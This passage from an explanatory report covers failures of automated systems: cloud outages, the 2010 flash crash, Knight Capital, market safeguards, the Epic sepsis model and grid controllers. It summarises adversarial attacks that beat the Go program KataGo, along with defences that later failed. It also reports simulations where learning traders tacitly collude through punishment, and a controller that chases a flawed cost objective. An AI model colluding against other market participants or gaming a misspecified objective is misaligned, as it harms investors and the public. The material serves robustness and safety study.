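1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. It then met unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
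3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.
5. The system was now in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. People had to repair it by hand.

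The DNS record disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers had identified the problem by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am, but other systems still had problems. AWS's physical servers had lost contact with the software that manages them, and so many tried to re-register at once that their attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively.

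Later that morning, health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the automatic system kept removing working equipment and putting it back. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal, which restored the missing capacity. The disruption ended at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began. It affected Slack, Snapchat and many other services, according to *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

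AWS blames a timing error in ordinary software and mentions no learned model. A learned Planner wouldn't have helped, because the plans were correct. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. Load balancers spread requests over servers, and AWS also decided to limit how much capacity each one can remove when health checks fail. The ARPANET's engineers had similarly capped how much a link's cost could change in one step.

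### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

The next failure involved a learned model more directly. Cloudflare's bot detector estimates whether a person or a program sent each request. It needs a file listing the request traits, called features, that its model uses. Because bot operators keep changing their tactics, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

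At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that builds the feature file did not specify which database's columns to list, so under the new permissions it also returned columns from a second, underlying database, which filled the file with duplicates. The software that handles customers' traffic had reserved memory for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

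By 11:28 visitors to customers' websites were getting error pages. The cause was hard to find because engineers were updating the database in stages. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack, especially because the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down by coincidence. At 14:24 they stopped the automatic file updates, and by 14:30 they had installed an older file and most traffic was flowing. Everything was working again at 17:06. X, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies affected, according to ThousandEyes (2025).

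On Cloudflare's newer software, the crash came before the model could score a request. On the older software, traffic kept flowing, but every request received a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away real people. The zeros came from the broken input file rather than a model error, but the effect on a blocked visitor was the same.

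Even an accurate model therefore adds ways for a network to fail, because it depends on a steady supply of data and on the software that delivers it. Frequent updates help the detector keep up with new bots, but they also carried the bad file to every machine within minutes. Cloudflare says it will now check its own files as strictly as it checks data from customers, and add more switches to turn off individual features across the network. The engineers ended the outage by restoring an old file, and a simple fallback would have been to keep the last good file whenever a new one failed its checks.

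## High-speed trading

Trading programs compete with one another for money, unlike the routers inside one network, which work towards the same goal. Exchanges match their orders without human approval, so trading has a longer record of closed-loop failures than most sectors. The two best-known failures, in 2010 and 2012, involved programs that followed fixed rules. The evidence that programs that learn their strategies would behave badly in other ways comes from simulations.

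### The order book

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of the orders to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A simple one might look like this:

| Shares wanted | Price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.02 | 600 |
| | $10.01 | 400 |
| 500 | $9.99 | |
| 300 | $9.98 | |

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers (the bid) and the lowest price a seller asks, which is 2 cents in this example. A buyer who wants 600 shares immediately pays $10.01 for the first 400 and $10.02 for the rest. A more patient buyer can add a bid to the list and wait. The exchange fills the best-priced orders first, and when prices are equal, it fills the earliest order first.

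A market maker posts a bid and an ask at the same time and hopes that both will trade. Buying at $9.99 and selling at $10.01 earns 2 cents a share. The market maker risks trading with someone who knows more. Suppose the share is worth $10.00, and one customer in ten knows that it is about to move by 10 cents. The market maker earns 1 cent a share from each of the other nine and loses 9 cents to the informed one, so it only breaks even. If informed customers were more common, it would need a wider spread between its bid and ask.

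*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) states that high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most exchanges by the late 2000s. Early studies found that automated trading narrowed spreads, which makes trading cheaper for everyone else.

### Why speed pays

Suppose stock-index futures in Chicago jump, and the share is now worth $10.05. The market maker is still offering to sell at $10.01, so its program sends a cancellation while rival programs send orders to buy. If a rival's order arrives first, the market maker loses 4 cents a share.

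Each firm has to pay for faster equipment because its rivals have it, and investors end up covering the cost through wider spreads. Aldridge compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody joined the race for speed. A study of message records from the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders, found that races to trade first were frequent, lasted microseconds and accounted for a substantial share of trading volume.

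An exchange could end the race for speed by holding batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval and fill them together at a single price. An order that arrived a microsecond earlier would then have no advantage. No new price can form between auctions, though. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, and small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and more accurately priced. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

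### How a market maker sets its prices

A market maker that buys more than it sells is left holding stock, and loses money if the price falls. In 2008 Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published a formula for the price around which such a trader should centre its quotes, called the reservation price:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the midpoint between the best bid and ask, q is how much stock the trader holds, γ is its aversion to risk, σ is how much the price typically moves, and T − t is the time until it stops trading.

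Suppose a share trades around $100, and the trader holds three more blocks of stock than it wants. With γ = 0.1, σ = 2 and half a day left, the adjustment is 3 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.60, so r is $99.40. If the trader quotes 50 cents either side of r, it bids $98.90 and asks $99.90. Without the surplus, it would bid $99.50 and ask $100.50. The lower ask attracts buyers and the lower bid discourages sellers, so the surplus tends to shrink. A trader that had sold three blocks too many would have q = −3 and raise both quotes by 60 cents.

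### Which parts are learned

The formula is a fixed rule, but a learned model can supply its inputs, as at Swissgrid. One such input is a forecast of the price a few seconds ahead. A large neural network is too slow to react within microseconds, so the fastest decisions usually follow simple rules, and slower models adjust the settings.

Firms also use machine learning for order execution, splitting a large order into small ones so that it moves the price as little as possible. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) note in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning. The order type is in live use, but it only handles orders that investors have already decided to place.

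Official surveys differ widely on how common machine learning is because they count different things. The Dutch markets regulator reported in 2023 that the trading firms it studied used machine learning in at least 80% of their trading algorithms, mainly to predict prices. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms were using AI, but only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The British survey also covered banks and insurers, which often use AI for purposes other than trading. Neither survey measured the share of orders determined by a machine-learning model, which would be the most useful figure here.

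### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, explained what happened in a joint report, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

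1. At 2:32 pm in New York, with markets already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time it took.
2. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts at first. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon began to sell as well.
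3. The fast traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. By 2:45:28 the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the amount that morning. The price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the last 6 of those points took five milliseconds.
5. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

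The selling rule was flawed because it relied on trading volume, which is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If investors trade 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders pass another 50,000 back and forth in the same minute, it sells 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared. The program did not use machine learning, and anyone who read its rule could have seen that it ignored the price.

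According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price beyond a set range, which was 6 points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to supply the missing bids. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim, since the price stopped falling at the pause.

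The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 pm more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Some orders traded against "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that no one expected to trade. CME Group called for an end to stub quotes.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report traces the chain of events back to the mutual fund's sell program, but several researchers have disputed the program's role. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program could not have pushed the price down by trading immediately against waiting bids, because it never sent orders of that kind. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that about half of the program's orders were of that kind. The same work suggests that the usual link between the E-mini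 and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken, which would have kept out buyers who normally profit from closing price gaps between the two.

The joint report's figures also suggest that the program's sales alone do not explain the crash. It sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts while the price was falling, and more than half after the pause, when the price was recovering. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with using a program to place large sell orders that he did not intend to fill. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have contributed to the crash, but how much they mattered on 6 May remains disputed.

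The disagreement about high-frequency traders matters more for automated markets in general. Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified every account trading the E-mini, and found that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when the price collapsed. The intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Slides on the study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, state more bluntly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

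Aldridge accepts that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but says they amplified it. Both can be true. A program can follow its usual rule and still do harm, because a rule that suits a market full of buyers may be a bad one when the buyers have left. Neither a test on ordinary days nor an alarm for unusual behaviour by the fast traders would have caught this.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

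The second failure began at a single company, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. The SEC's enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the company lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

Knight's order router received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg.

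In late July 2012 technicians installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. One technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

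The router sent out millions of orders while processing 212 from customers. In about 45 minutes it traded 397 million shares in 4 million transactions, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back.

Knight's staff had chances to stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Managers saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show it. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working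 correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Like the sell program of 2010, Power Peg was not a learned program, so retraining would have been irrelevant. The SEC says a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A learned trading program would also run on servers and need the same checks. Its errors would be harder to diagnose, because engineers couldn't find the reason for its orders by reading a few lines of code.

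### Learned traders that collude in simulation

A trained trading algorithm can also cause harm while working exactly as its developers intended. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and each share either of them buys raises the price by $1. The table gives one trader's profit for each combination of purchases.

| | Other buys 3 | Other buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
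| Trader buys 3 | $18 | $15 |
| Trader buys 4 | $20 | $16 |

Buying four is better whatever the other trader does, so competition leads both to buy four and earn $16. If both held back and bought three, each would earn $18. People who agree to hold back are running a cartel, which is usually illegal. Dou and colleagues wanted to know whether learning programs would arrive at the same restraint without an agreement.

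The simulated market has two or more informed traders, a "noise trader" who sends random orders, a group of investors who respond to the price but not to news, and a market maker who sets the price. In each round, the informed traders learn the true value of a new asset and choose from 15 order sizes. They can't communicate, and they don't know whom they are trading against.

Each trader keeps a table of estimates, Q, of how much profit an action will bring in a given situation. As in Boyan and Littman's routing experiment, it corrects an estimate after each action, here by moving it 1% of the way towards the round's profit plus 95% of the best Q in the next situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. The traders choose actions at random at first, then increasingly choose the action with the highest Q. The researchers ran 1,000 separate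 simulations for each set of market conditions.

The traders earned more than competing traders would across a wide range of conditions, in two quite different ways:

- **Punishment.** When there is little random trading, the last price reveals whether someone bought too much. The traders learn to hold back while prices move moderately and to trade aggressively after a large move, which makes cheating unprofitable. With two traders, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, or roughly three quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could make. When the researchers removed the last price from what the traders could observe, the extra profit vanished.
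- **A learning bias.** When there is a lot of random trading, large orders sometimes lose a great deal through bad luck. The program gives that action a low Q and seldom tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. Lucky results correct themselves, because the program repeats the action and finds out that it was overrated. All the traders end up too cautious, and they profit from one another's caution.

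Dou and colleagues call these "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both make shares harder to trade and prices less accurate, but they need different remedies. Limiting what a program can remember may prevent punishment, but may also worsen the learning bias.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This is a fair point about law and blame, and Dou and colleagues say that such behaviour falls outside current antitrust enforcement, which looks for communication or shared intent. But his objection doesn't settle whether other investors would get worse prices.

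A more serious objection is that the simulated market differs greatly from a real one. The traders know the asset's value exactly, and the rules never change. Learning took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds, or six hours to a year and a half at one round per millisecond. Firms usually train in private simulators without their real competitors, so they might never learn the punishments. The learning bias doesn't require contact between the firms, but it leaves them open to exploitation. When the researchers forced one trader to buy more aggressively in a noisy market, it made more money and the other didn't respond. A competitor with a better learning method could do the same. Collusion also generally weakened as the number of traders rose towards nine. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and call for tests with realistic market data.

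Newer work addresses part of the objection. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, replaced the tables with neural networks and gave each program the realistic task of selling 100 units of a stock in ten steps while a second program did the same. Selling quickly lowers the price for both. All ten pairs of programs learned to sell more slowly at first than competing traders would, which reduced both sides' costs. Each pair needed only 40,000 practice sales.

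The researchers then forced one program to make a different first trade, chosen to be profitable if the other program didn't react. The other program sold faster over the next four steps. In all 10,000 test cases, the first program lost more than it had gained, while the punishment cost the other program almost nothing. However, there were only two traders, the price had almost no random movement, and the researchers tested only one kind of cheating. Koulouris and Campajola also cite a simulation of electricity markets in which learning bidders sometimes punished one another, so the problem may not be limited to finance.

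### Stops that work at machine speed

Exchanges and regulators can't rely on a person to catch a bad order in time, so they require automatic stops.

| Stop | Who applies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Trading firm or broker | Rejects an order that is too large, too far from the market price or beyond the firm's capital limit |
| Kill switch | Trading firm, broker or exchange | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones |
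| Price band | Exchange | Prevents trades too far from the recent price; in US shares, a five-minute pause follows if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt | All US share exchanges | Stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |

Pre-trade limits are the market equivalent of a safety shield. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 has required them since 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that look wrong because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

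Knight was already subject to this rule when it failed. Its compliance staff had listed the company's controls and concluded that they were sufficient, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement case under the rule. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

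The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. It requires firms to test trading algorithms before use, to limit the price, value and number of orders, and to have a kill switch that can cancel all unfilled orders. Real-time monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades and lost under $1 million in five seconds, although a person or system would still have had to act on the alert to stop the trading.

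Both sets of rules apply to learned and hand-written programs. They are much better suited to stopping runaway orders than collusion, because a program that colludes by trading less than its competitors would expect stays well within every limit on size and price.

Later episodes show that these stops limit damage but can also fail or cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, price bands led to nearly 1,300 trading pauses in US shares and funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it owns, so pauses in those shares made it harder for traders to work out what the fund was worth. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide halt stopped US trading on four days, giving traders 15 minutes to think each time. The S&P 500 still closed down 12% on one of those days, 16 March.

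In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million and mistakenly created a $444 billion order. The bank's limits blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a program that sells large orders in small pieces. As at Knight, the program carried out a human mistake without checking whether it made sense, and it had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. The limits prevented much greater damage, but a sensible cap on order size would have rejected the whole order.

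A price band also depends on accurate data. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the bands for New York-listed shares triggered pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth over $600,000 each, briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value, and the exchange cancelled the mistaken trades. Cloudflare's safeguard also failed because of bad data, in its case a faulty feature file.

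New US tariffs tested market safeguards again in April 2025. The S&P 500 fell 6% on 4 April, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. On 7 April a safeguard briefly stopped trading in Japan's Nikkei futures. In New York that morning, a false report that the tariffs would be paused helped swing the S&P 500 from a loss of almost 5% to a gain of more than 3%, and the index fell back when the White House denied the report. These swings did not trigger a market-wide halt, which depends only on how far the index has fallen since the previous close.

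## How a superhuman system can still fail

The crude programs behind the trading losses of 2010 and 2012 were not superhuman. But "superhuman" usually describes average results against people, so a superhuman system can still make a mistake that a beginner would avoid. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go.

### The attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat it:

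1. The opposing program started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses.
2. On each turn it searched ahead, using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no direct access to its parameters.
3. Training used only the opposing program's moves, so the program learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
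4. The first games were against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the program won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search further ahead.

The first program trained this way got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the program was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then repeated the training. The next program found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

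The table gives its results against KataGo without the passing rule. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the opposing program |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching further helps KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. If an infrastructure controller failed in the same way, a fallback triggered by a drop in its confidence would take over too late.

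The opposing program is bad enough at Go that amateurs can beat it, although they have no chance against KataGo. Training the opposing program took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

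### Defences that stopped only the old attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting version of KataGo and two defences of their own. In the first, they alternately trained an attacker and retrained KataGo, for nine rounds. In the second, they built a new Go program using a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, because KataGo's network mainly combines information from neighbouring points and this might explain why it misjudges large rings.

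| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | The original attacker never won | One attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Lost a few percent of games | One attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits; another won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker | One attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits |

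The defences made attacks harder, but the new attackers that beat retrained versions of KataGo needed at most about a quarter of the computing used to train the version they beat, and some needed only about a twentieth. Nearly all still used rings, varying their size, position and the stones inside in ways a person would find trivial. The retrained networks had evidently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general. One attacker found a new kind of weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits per move, but fewer when KataGo searched further.

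Because the transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that its copies don't create. A grid controller trained in a single simulator could have the same problem.

Later work has improved on these results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both kinds of network layer. On 24 games from the original attack, the mixed network reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But that attack was an old one, and the earlier defences also did well against old attacks before losing to new ones. In July 2026 KataGo's developers released the first official version to support transformer networks, which play better than all its previous networks. Playing strength is a poor guide to how well they would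 resist a new attacker, since KataGo was already far stronger than any person when it lost.

### When a rare weakness matters

Chess engines have blind spots too. In a "fortress", one side has fewer pieces but the other can't break through, so the game is a draw. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum essay, gives an example in which White has extra pieces but can't use them to win. A human player soon sees this, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress.

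A reader of the essay replied that fortresses are too rare to be worth fixing. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in many games against other versions of the engine, and better fortress detection adds too little strength to justify the extra complexity. The reader thought it would be fairly easy to build a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall. Leaving the flaw in place is sensible for chess, because Stockfish loses only half a point when it misjudges a fortress and still beats everyone.

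The same reasoning applies to some infrastructure. An occasional mistake is acceptable when it does limited harm and something else can compensate for it, as the fast reserve does for Swissgrid's ordinary forecasting errors.

A controller that outperforms human operators overall can still be unacceptable if one mistake can black out a city. Controllers make so many decisions that they regularly face rare situations. One that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a situation with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring at each decision will arise about once a year on average. On a grid, unusual situations also tend to occur together, because a storm can damage several lines in an hour and leave fewer reserves to absorb a mistake.

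The rarity of a situation also gives no protection if somebody can profit from causing it. KataGo's weakness apparently went unexploited for years, but after learning the strategy, Pelrine won more than nine games in ten against a top-ranked bot. Traders and bot operators have obvious reasons to look for similar weaknesses. A good record in normal use is weak evidence that a system will withstand a determined opponent, and so is a perfect score on a few chosen cases, such as the ten new outages in the ISO New England voltage study.

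### The Epic sepsis model

Distribution shift can make a model fail even in ordinary situations. It can be hard to tell whether this has happened, as with one hospital prediction model.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model only raises alerts, and clinicians decide what to do.

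Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found only 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts on 18% of patients. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

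Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis, rather than from differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's records. Epic used billing codes to identify cases, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and didn't count alerts as successes if they came after treatment had begun.

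There is better evidence that the patients matter too. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) later tested that version at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and changing definitions can't explain that spread because they used one definition of sepsis throughout. But the AUC of a newer version tuned to each site also varied, from 0.82 to 0.92, so some patients are probably just harder to predict.

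This second version, which Epic released in 2022, beat the first at all four sites. After tuning, though, the sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. Even with a suitable threshold at each site, only 13–26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

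Conditions can also stay stable for a while. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version of the sepsis model on early 2023 records from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They tested it on patients from March to August 2024 and found no decline in accuracy over those months.

The verdict on Epic's sepsis model depends on which version researchers count. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the model. Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models. That is a fair point about the product, but Wong and colleagues write that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

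A power company that bought a controller trained elsewhere would face similar problems. It would have to adjust the controller to its own equipment, and do so again after big changes such as Switzerland's new price for mismatches. It would also have to check how often dangerous days occur. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of dangerous days and also goes off on 4% of safe ones, roughly the sepsis model's error rates at its best site. If one day in 1,000 is dangerous, the alarm will go off about 40 times in 1,000 days, and on average fewer than one of those alarms will be right.

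### Lower average cost, more blackouts

Some failures need neither a strange situation nor a changed world. A controller can do exactly what its objective rewards, and the objective can be wrong. Suppose a grid company compares its present method with a new controller trained to minimise daily operating cost. A large blackout would cost the region €1 billion. The expected cost of a day is then:

expected cost = operating cost + chance of a blackout × €1 billion

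| | Present method | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per day | €700,000 | €660,000 |
| Chance of a blackout per day | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected blackout cost per day | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| Total expected cost per day | €720,000 | €760,000 |
| Chance of a blackout within ten years | 7% | 31% |

The new controller saves €40,000 a day, or €14.6 million a year, by the measure it was trained on, but when the cost of blackouts is included, it costs an average of €40,000 a day more than the old method. The company would probably not notice this in a trial, because the first year has a 96% chance of passing without a blackout. Managers would see a year of savings and could reasonably conclude that the controller works.

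Adding the cost of blackouts to the objective helps, but somebody has to estimate that cost. The two methods break even when the extra risk costs as much as the controller saves:

(1/10,000 − 1/50,000) × blackout cost = €40,000

This gives a blackout cost of €500 million. If the true cost were €400 million, the new controller would be cheaper on average even with blackouts included, at €700,000 a day against €708,000, but it would still make a blackout five times as likely. People might reasonably object to that, especially if the company kept the savings and its customers suffered the blackouts. They would then need a limit on the chance of a blackout as well as an estimate of its cost.

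The objective in the three-node example also left out future blackouts, so it favoured a layout that a single fault could black out. In simulated markets, programs trained only for profit learned to behave like a cartel, because their objective did not include other investors.

Even the choice of what to predict is a judgement about what matters. Dutta and colleagues applied three accepted definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They counted 2,366 cases under one definition and 5,832 under another. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition, and was highest for one not used in training. A grid company faces a similar choice when it defines an unsafe state, because a controller trained to avoid overloads will not necessarily avoid low voltage.

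### Acting correctly on a false picture

A controller can have a good objective, up-to-date training and no blind spots, and still do harm because its measurements are wrong. Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 MW and is carrying 95 MW, but its meter is stuck at 60 MW. A controller that needs to move 30 MW onto some line calculates that this one has 40 MW to spare, and raises its flow to 125 MW. This would have been the right decision if the reading had been correct. The meter still shows 60 MW afterwards, so the controller gets no sign of the overload.

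Grid control centres guard against a stuck meter by comparing measurements with one another. If 95 MW flows into a substation and leaves on two other lines carrying 50 and 45 MW, a meter on the incoming line that is wrong by 35 MW will disagree with the other two, and state estimation can discount it. This check requires more instruments than the minimum needed to calculate the flows, and it works less well if several readings are wrong in ways that agree, as could happen if a faulty software update affected every meter of one type.

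A system can also fail because a measurement is missing. Epic's second sepsis model isn't reliable during a patient's first hour in hospital unless the results of a blood count are available, and its developer recommends ignoring the scores in that case. Wong and colleagues excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could produce a usable score. Ignoring a bad score is sensible when doctors are there to examine the patient. But a controller in a closed loop needs a fallback that works without the missing reading, because an overloaded power line keeps heating up while the controller does nothing.

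Attackers can also falsify measurements. Saman Zonouz, whose laboratory at Georgia Tech studies power-system security, calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid", according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). In several studies, his laboratory has shown that false or manipulated data can fool AI systems. It has also combined AI with knowledge of how power systems work to detect attacks in near real time. Zonouz aims for a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it.

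False data can also mislead hand-written controllers, but an engineer can usually read their rules and see which measurement affects which action. A learned grid controller may take in hundreds or thousands of numbers, any of which might influence any action, so it is harder to work out in advance which false readings would be dangerous.

### What a better model would cure

One way to find the source of a failure is to imagine a perfect decision-maker with the same information and objective as the system. If it would have avoided the mistake, a better model could prevent the failure. Otherwise, someone has to change the objective or the information.

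| Failure | Would a better model cure it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
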